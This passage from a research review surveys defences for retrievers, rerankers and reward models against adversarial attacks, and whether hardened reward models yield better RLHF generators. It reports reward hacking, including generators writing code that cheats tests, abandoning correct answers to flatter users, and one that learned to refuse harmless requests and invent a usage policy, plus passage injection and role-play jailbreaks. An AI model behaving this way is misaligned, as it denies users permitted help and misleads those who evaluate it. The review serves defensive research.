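The retriever's weights are probably so large because it scores with cosine similarity. These scores can't exceed 1 and often differ by only a few hundredths, so squaring a rise in score gives a tiny number. A developer who copied the reranker's weight of 2 for string edits into the retriever would have got almost no adversarial training. Settings may be easier to reuse within one role. Tamber and colleagues applied the 3-billion-parameter reward model's settings to one with 8 billion parameters, and its average accuracy rose from 66.9% to 67.8%, but they did not run their attacks on the larger model.

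A stronger kind of transfer would be to harden one model and then use it in several roles. The closest test comes from models that handle images as well as text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in a shared space, and developers use the text encoder as a part in many other systems. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained a new text encoder $f_\theta$ to stay close to the original one when a caption $S$ contains a typo:

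$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{S_i'}\;\big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S_i')\big\rVert^2$$

where $S_i'$ is a version of the caption with one character changed. To find a damaging change quickly, the training procedure puts a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that moves the vector furthest, and then tries 50 random characters there. It rejects changes that create a new English word, because changing a letter can legitimately change what a caption describes.

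The target is always the original encoder's vector for the clean caption. The hardened encoder can therefore take the original's place in a larger system without anyone having to retrain the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this in several tasks:

- In sorting news stories by topic, accuracy under a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to about 63% in a version of CLIP whose image encoder was already robust.
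- In searching for images, two changed characters cut the share of queries with the right image in first place from 49.1% to 30.7% for one standard CLIP model. With hardened encoders, it fell only from 48.7% to 40.2%.
- In generating images with Stable Diffusion XL, two changed characters led the original system to draw something completely different for two of the first five test captions. With the hardened encoders, all five images still resembled the originals.

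So a hardened component can stay protected in new uses. But in all these tests the attacker targeted the text encoder itself, and hardening the text encoder did not protect a vulnerable image encoder. On altered photographs, accuracy stayed at zero until the image encoder was hardened too. The larger models also lost some ordinary accuracy. One ranked the right image first for 60.6% of clean queries before hardening and 56.0% after.

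Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that they have not tried their method in RAG. It would need to change, because they attack the queries with a typo or two, while a spammer writes the passages and can alter any number of words. A more basic obstacle is that a base language model, unlike CLIP's encoder, which goes into the larger system unchanged, needs much more training to become a retriever, a reranker or a reward model, and that training could undo the hardening. Someone could test this by hardening one Qwen3 model, training it as usual for two roles and then attacking both.

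### Methods from a single role

Other researchers have designed defences for one role at a time. Several of these defences are more alike than their names suggest, and some of the ideas could be applied to another role with little change.

For search, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, penalise changes in the order of the results. Their loss is

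$$\lambda L_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

with $\lambda=0.5$. The first term is the ordinary ranking loss. The second compares the model's ranking before and after the attacker replaces some words with synonyms. In one version, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the attacked scores give to the original order:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s'_j}}{\sum_{k=j}^{n}e^{s'_k}}$$

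where $s'_j$ is the score after the attack of the document that was originally in place $j$. Take three documents with scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the attack changes nothing, the loss is 0.72. If it raises the last document's score to 3, which puts that document first, the loss is 3.53.

Before the defence, synonym swaps moved a document up the ranking 92.1% of the time in a ranker built on BERT, an older language model. Adding attacked documents to the training data in the usual way cut this to 55.1% and slightly worsened ordinary rankings. The best version of the new loss cut it to 36.1% and slightly improved them. Liu and colleagues tested only the synonym attack they trained against and left unseen attacks to future work. Nothing in the loss is specific to search, so it could also be used to train a reward model, which produces a ranking when it scores several responses to one prompt.

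Reward models can learn to judge responses by their length, a problem that looks specific to them. If 80% of the responses that people preferred are longer than their rivals, a model can be right 80% of the time by choosing the longer one. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds responses to *other* prompts to the training data. A response to the right prompt always beats one to the wrong prompt, however long or well formatted the latter is, and two responses to wrong prompts count as a tie. Accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, and Bukharin and colleagues also found the approach effective. Rerankers get similar training by default, because they have always learned from passages that don't answer the query.

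The evidence on paraphrasing appears contradictory. It was the weakest method in the experiments of Tamber and colleagues, but Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, found that it protected reward models from many changes that the training had never included. Their training fits the reward to a human rating $r$ while holding the scores of a response $y$ and its paraphrase $\tilde y$ together:

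$$\big(s(x,y)-r\big)^2+\alpha\big(s(x,y)-s(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. They then applied 28 kinds of change to benchmark questions and answers, including typos, extra quotation marks, translation into Spanish and back, and renamed variables in computer code. The table shows how often the model still preferred the better response.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training: original / changed | Paraphrase training: original / changed |
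|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% / 78.3% | 90.5% / 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% / 54.1% | 66.4% / 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% / 75.3% | 78.9% / 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% / 65.9% | 84.9% / 69.1% |

After paraphrase training, accuracy on changed texts fell less on average in every category. This is partly because the hardened model started lower, and on safety prompts it ended lower too. In the other three categories, it was more accurate on the changed texts than the original model. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 points to 1.4 on chat prompts and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety prompts, but it hardly changed on difficult chat prompts (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on reasoning prompts (4.9 to 5.5). The average loss from all the other changes fell in every category, including from 17.1 points to 8.9 on difficult chat prompts. The penalty used in training may work by making the model less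 sensitive to wording in general.

The two studies probably disagree because Wu and colleagues choose their changes in advance and apply them without looking at the model's scores, while Tamber and colleagues run a search that tries thousands of edits and keeps the ones that work. A model can become less sensitive to most changes and still have a few weak points, which a long search will find. Wu and colleagues expect attacks tailored to a model to do more damage than their fixed changes. Paraphrase training may therefore be a sensible precaution against careless typing and odd formatting, but there is little reason to rely on it against someone who can query the model repeatedly.

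Shared tests for reward model defences have begun to appear. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, compares RRM with a newer method, CROME, on the changes from reWordBench. Such tests make it easier to choose between reward model defences, but they don't show whether those defences would also help a reranker.

*HARVE* (2026) hardens a reward model without training it. A typical reward model computes an internal vector $\mathbf{h}$ for a response and takes its dot product with a fixed vector $\mathbf{v}$ to get the reward. HARVE compares good responses with versions that exploit a known weakness, finds the directions in which their internal vectors differ, and removes those directions from $\mathbf{v}$. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_m$, the new vector is

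$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\sum_{k=1}^{m}(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}_k)\,\mathbf{u}_k$$

Moving along any of these directions then no longer affects the reward. Across eight reward models, this edit improved resistance to 13 patterns of reward hacking, did better than further training, and preserved general accuracy. It needs examples of each weakness, so it could miss unknown ones. The same edit should be possible in a reranker whose last layer also outputs a single number. It would not work directly on a dense retriever, which compares passages with a vector that changes with each query, so there is no fixed vector to edit.

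For generators, Tamber and colleagues describe two methods that also rely on shifted embeddings. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) trained on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, which often improved resistance to several families of attack. *MixAT* (2025) combined shifted embeddings with paraphrased harmful prompts and found that the two complement each other. Both methods tended to make generators less useful, whereas PGD tended to improve retrievers and rerankers. One possible reason is that a generator trained this way has to learn when to refuse, and may start refusing reasonable requests. A reranker always has to return a ranking, so it can't become unhelpful in this way.

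### Filters and warnings

A developer who can't retrain a model can try to catch attacked texts before they reach it. Filtering a search collection protects the retriever, the reranker and the generator at once. Tamber and Lin trained two classifiers to recognise passages with injected content. Both learned from the same kinds of inserted queries and keywords, but the inserted sentences were random web sentences for one classifier and potentially hateful sentences for the other.

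The first classifier missed at most 2.2% of attacked passages of any type when they came from the kind of web text it had trained on. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, it missed 8.9% of inserted random sentences and 12.7% of hateful ones. The second classifier spotted hateful sentences better but missed between 12% and 26% of random ones. It also missed more than 10% of inserted queries on two collections, against at most 0.5% for the first, though both had the same training on queries. Earlier detectors had the same weakness, working well only on the manipulations they had trained on.

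The false alarms are probably a bigger obstacle. The first classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary web passages, which would remove about 106,000 of the collection's 8.8 million passages. If one passage in 10,000 contained an injection, the filter would remove roughly 120 harmless passages for each injected passage it caught. The second classifier flagged 12.6% of passages in a collection of financial forum posts. Tamber and Lin suspect that it mistook the posters' coarse language for injected abuse.

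Injection training looks much better, since it cut the reranker's failures to 0.20% and removed nothing from the collection. But Tamber and colleagues took their test sentences from the same two sources as their training sentences, and inserted them into passages from only one collection. The classifiers also did well under those conditions. Nobody has shown that an injection-trained reranker would still resist hateful sentences, or advertisements in medical papers.

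The easiest defence to add to an LLM judge is a warning in the prompt. Tamber and Lin told GPT-4o to give a 0 to any passage with harmful content unrelated to the query, and never to give a 3 to one with completely unrelated content. On the 2019 queries, the share of passages with a random sentence that still got a 3 fell from 42.5% to 9.8%, and the share with a hateful sentence fell from 24.0% to 0.9%. But the judge agreed less with human assessors on ordinary passages. Its average error on the four-point scale rose by 13% on the 2019 queries (from 0.563 to 0.637) and by 22% on the 2020 queries (from 0.461 to 0.564). The warning is also hard to carry over to other roles, because a dense retriever trained only to turn text into vectors can't be expected to follow it.

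## Does a more robust reward model produce a better generator?

A reward model is used to train a generator, so making it more robust to attacks is worthwhile only if the generator improves. RLHF directly tests whether it does, because training continually pushes the generator toward outputs that the reward model overrates.

### What the generator gains from errors

RLHF raises the generator's average reward minus the drift penalty, $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$, where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generator $\pi$ is from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Suppose that the reward is the sum of a response's true quality and an error:

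$$R_\theta(x,y)=R^*(x,y)+e(x,y)$$

The generator can get a higher reward by writing better responses or by writing responses that the reward model overrates more, and the algorithm reinforces both equally. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as training that increases the learned reward $R_\theta$ while reducing the true reward $R^*$.

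The drift penalty limits hacking, but it can't tell quality from error. If training ran all the way to the best possible solution, the generator would follow

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.5, and the starting model is equally likely to write either, then with $\beta=0.1$ the trained generator would write the overrated one $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the other. Raising the penalty to $\beta=0.5$ would reduce this to 2.7 times, but it would also hold back a response that really is better by 0.5 just as much. A more robust reward model should reduce the error without holding back real improvements.

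### The general recipe in RLHF

Tamber and colleagues ran this test with two generators, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared reward models without adversarial training with ones given the combined training at medium or high strength, using two drift penalties, $\beta=0.01$ and $\beta=0.02$. To put all rewards on one scale, they normalized each reward model's scores using the mean and spread of its scores for the starting generator's responses. A run had about 640 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four responses to each, so the generator received roughly 330,000 scores.

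The finished 8-billion-parameter generators then answered 1,774 prompts from two benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard. Gemini 3 Flash scored pairs of their answers on a scale from −2 to 2, judging each pair in both orders. In the table, "hardened" means medium-strength combined training, and a positive score favours the first generator.

| Comparison | $\beta$ | First wins | Tie | Second wins | Average score |
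|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model vs no RLHF | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% | +0.29 |
| Ordinary reward model vs no RLHF | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% | +0.21 |
| Hardened reward model vs no RLHF | 0.01 | 57.5% | 4.1% | 38.4% | +0.34 |
| Hardened reward model vs no RLHF | 0.02 | 55.4% | 7.2% | 37.4% | +0.32 |
| Hardened vs ordinary reward model | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% | +0.07 |
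| Hardened vs ordinary reward model | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% | +0.10 |

The gain from hardening is statistically significant but small. If a tie counts as half a win, the generator trained with the hardened reward model won about 52% of the time at the weaker penalty and 53% at the stronger one. The gain looks more useful when compared with what RLHF achieved without hardening. At $\beta=0.02$, hardening raised the average advantage over the starting model from 0.21 to 0.32.

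High-strength training did about as well as medium-strength training. For the 3-billion-parameter generator, Tamber and colleagues give only training curves, which don't show whether its answers improved. Their significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs, and repeating the same run might shift a 52% win rate.

### Less hacking or a better reward model

Generators trained with hardened reward models also drifted less from the starting model, and those trained with the high-strength version drifted least. Tamber and colleagues consider the lower drift, combined with the higher win rates, consistent with reduced reward hacking.

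Lower drift alone would not show that a more robust reward model produces a better generator. A reward model that scored responses at random would also keep drift low, because it would give the generator nothing consistent to learn. The reward curves don't show it either, because each reward model's scores include its own errors.

Hacking may not explain much of the difference. The generator trained with the ordinary reward model had a larger advantage over the starting model when the drift penalty was weaker (0.29, up from 0.21). If it had been hacking heavily, the weaker penalty should have made its answers worse. Hardening also helped slightly less at the weaker penalty, where the generator has more room to exploit the reward model's errors. These differences are small, but they suggest that the runs ended before serious hacking began.

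The hardened reward model may simply have been better at judging preferences. At medium strength, its accuracy on ordinary preference pairs was 67.8%, compared with 66.9% without hardening. Tamber and colleagues reply that the high-strength version had a slightly higher loss on held-out examples than the ordinary model, yet trained an equally good generator. That's fair, but the high-strength version was still marginally more accurate, at 67.1%. In RLHF, they also tested only the combined training, so it isn't clear whether training on edits, injections or shifted embeddings made the difference.

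### Trusting the judge

All of these win rates depend on an LLM judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such a judge's scores can be badly misleading. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a small judge that reasons before it gives a score. The small judge had learned to imitate the judgments of a much larger model, which also rated the generator more and more highly as training went on.

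The generator had learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a usage policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred this generator's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. In the same study, judges that scored without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, even with a drift penalty.

Choosing a judge from another model family, as Tamber and colleagues did, is sensible but not a complete safeguard. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a Gemma generator trained against a Gemma judge. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. A Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, up from 35% before training to 62% and 64% in the two hacked runs it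 re-graded. When it had to solve each problem before seeing the answer, it accepted no more than 1% of wrong answers.

Tamber and colleagues' generators probably didn't learn a trick this effective, which would have produced a much larger win rate. But a mild preference in the judge for a certain length or tone could explain a gain of two or three points.

Problems with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate the features of a response that bear on its quality from those that don't. In RLHF on mathematics, this produced a small but real improvement in the accuracy of final answers, 1.5% on familiar benchmarks and 1.1% on unfamiliar ones.

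### Adv-RM

Adv-RM, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, is a defence built specifically for RLHF. It uses one generator to find the reward model's errors before another can exploit them:

1. Train an attacking generator, as described earlier, to write responses that the target reward model likes and a second one rejects.
2. Keep only the responses on which the models disagree unusually strongly, by at least 1.96 standard deviations more than they do on ordinary responses.
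3. Pair each of these with a good ordinary response, label the ordinary one as preferred and the attacker's as rejected, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the human preference data.
4. Train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Nobody has to label the new pairs, and each one addresses a mistake. Suppose the target reward model scores the attacker's response 2.0 and the ordinary one 0.5. A reward model that gave the same scores would incur a Bradley-Terry loss of $\log(1+e^{1.5})\approx1.70$ on that pair, compared with 0.20 if the scores were swapped.

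The method assumes that a response is bad if the reward models disagree strongly about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for true quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the attacker's responses but only −0.05 for ordinary ones, so disagreement barely predicted the quality of ordinary responses. This is a reason to use disagreement to find extreme cases rather than penalise it throughout RLHF, as some ensemble methods do.

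In the simulated RLHF runs, Adv-RM raised the generator's best quality only slightly. Its main effect was to reduce the decline that usually follows the peak. With real preference data and LLM judges, the generator continued to improve on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF, which did best at around step 80. A developer who knew when to stop would therefore lose little by using an ordinary reward model. But true quality is hard to monitor during training, so a wider margin for error in choosing when to stop is valuable.

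Achieving that margin takes much more compute. Ordinary RLHF took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the generator. Each round of Adv-RM requires training another generator and another reward model, so two rounds bring the total to 672. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the finished generator worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to overfitting, because the examples are not very diverse.

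### General or specific training

No published study seems to have compared Adv-RM and the general recipe in the same RLHF setup. Their existing results can't be compared directly because the experiments used different preference data, training algorithms and judges, and one paper mainly reports win rates while the other reports how long training stayed useful. The general recipe is simpler because it needs neither an attacking generator nor a second reward model.

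Some papers on other defences designed for reward models report larger gains than those from the general recipe. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a 7% higher win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark with responses 40% shorter, which makes it less likely that the judge was just rewarding length. Liu and colleagues' RRM raised a length-adjusted win rate on the same benchmark from 33.5% to 52.5%. However, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so the generator wasn't optimised directly against the reward model as it would be in RLHF.

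There is also a reason to expect training designed for RLHF to do better. An attack test measures whether a scoring model would accept a bad response, but the generator has to write that response before it can exploit the error. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is how often the generator produces a given trick, and $a$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a trick that appears in 2% of them and is accepted 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that appears in 0.5% and is accepted 90% of the time is rewarded about 1.2 times, even though an attack test would rank it as the worse flaw.

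Lyu and colleagues trained a small generator on mathematics problems against several LLM judges. In the 12 main runs where the generator exploited a trick, the first trick it exploited always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only six. No trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after the first trick takes hold. In three other runs, a trick with an exposure of only 0.89 to 1.46 later replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often. Lyu and colleagues had to teach the generator the tricks beforehand, because only 19 of its 174,760 natural responses contained any of them. Reward models give graded scores instead of accepting or rejecting, so the formula would need adapting for them.

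The generator may have improved so little, despite the large improvement in attack tests, because much of that improvement was against string edits and gradient-guided swaps, and a generator seldom writes scrambled words. Masked-model swaps, which produce more natural text, still succeeded 97.0% of the time against the hardened 3-billion-parameter reward model. Adv-RM's examples come from a generator trained by reinforcement learning, so they are probably closer to those that would arise in RLHF.

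Beigi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, testing Adv-RM and several other defences but not the general recipe. Their own method trains a "Hacker" generator to exploit the reward model and an "Auditor" network to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal vectors. During RLHF, they multiply the reward by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. With $\gamma=2$, a response with $A=0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A=0.21$ keeps 4%.

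The table gives some of their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means writing code that cheats the tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Code that passes held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RLHF | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| RLHF without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
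| Drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM reduced hacking more than the drift penalty or the ensemble did and kept the generator more useful, but a lot of hacking remained. Beigi and colleagues argue that two reward models trained on similar data both reward flattery, so an attacker that looks for disagreement between them never finds it. The general recipe also has no step that targets flattery. Among the defences, the Auditor came first on every measure, though its own designers set up the comparison.

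Even within this one role, training against one exploit protected unevenly against others. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, almost as well as one trained on length bias. But it cut code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while an Auditor trained on code gaming cut it to 19.6%.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, by Pathmanathan and Huang, proposes another way to find a reward model's errors, using the reward model to steer a generator toward responses that the reward model misjudges. Some defences are not tested in RLHF. *HARVE*, for example, measures only the robustness of the edited reward models.

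### Attacks on the finished generator

A generator trained with a hardened reward model may be no harder to jailbreak. In RLHF the adversary is the generator itself, which writes the responses, while a malicious user writes prompts, usually after training has ended. Accurate rewards on ordinary prompts don't guarantee that the generator will behave well on a prompt unlike any in training. Tamber and colleagues compared their trained generators on benchmark prompts but did not attack them.

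Reward models can influence how a generator responds to adversarial prompts. *CleanRM* (2026), which corrects for mistakes in preference labels, includes a few examples in which the prompt tells the generator to play an amoral character. Generators trained with five other reward models complied, in one case by encouraging a teenager to try drugs. The paper credits its corrected rewards with discouraging such responses. A few selected examples can't show how often this works, and label correction differs from adversarial training.

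Researchers could test whether hardening the reward model helps by running the same jailbreaks, with the same attack budget, against generators trained with either hardened or ordinary reward models. They would also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since a generator that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak.
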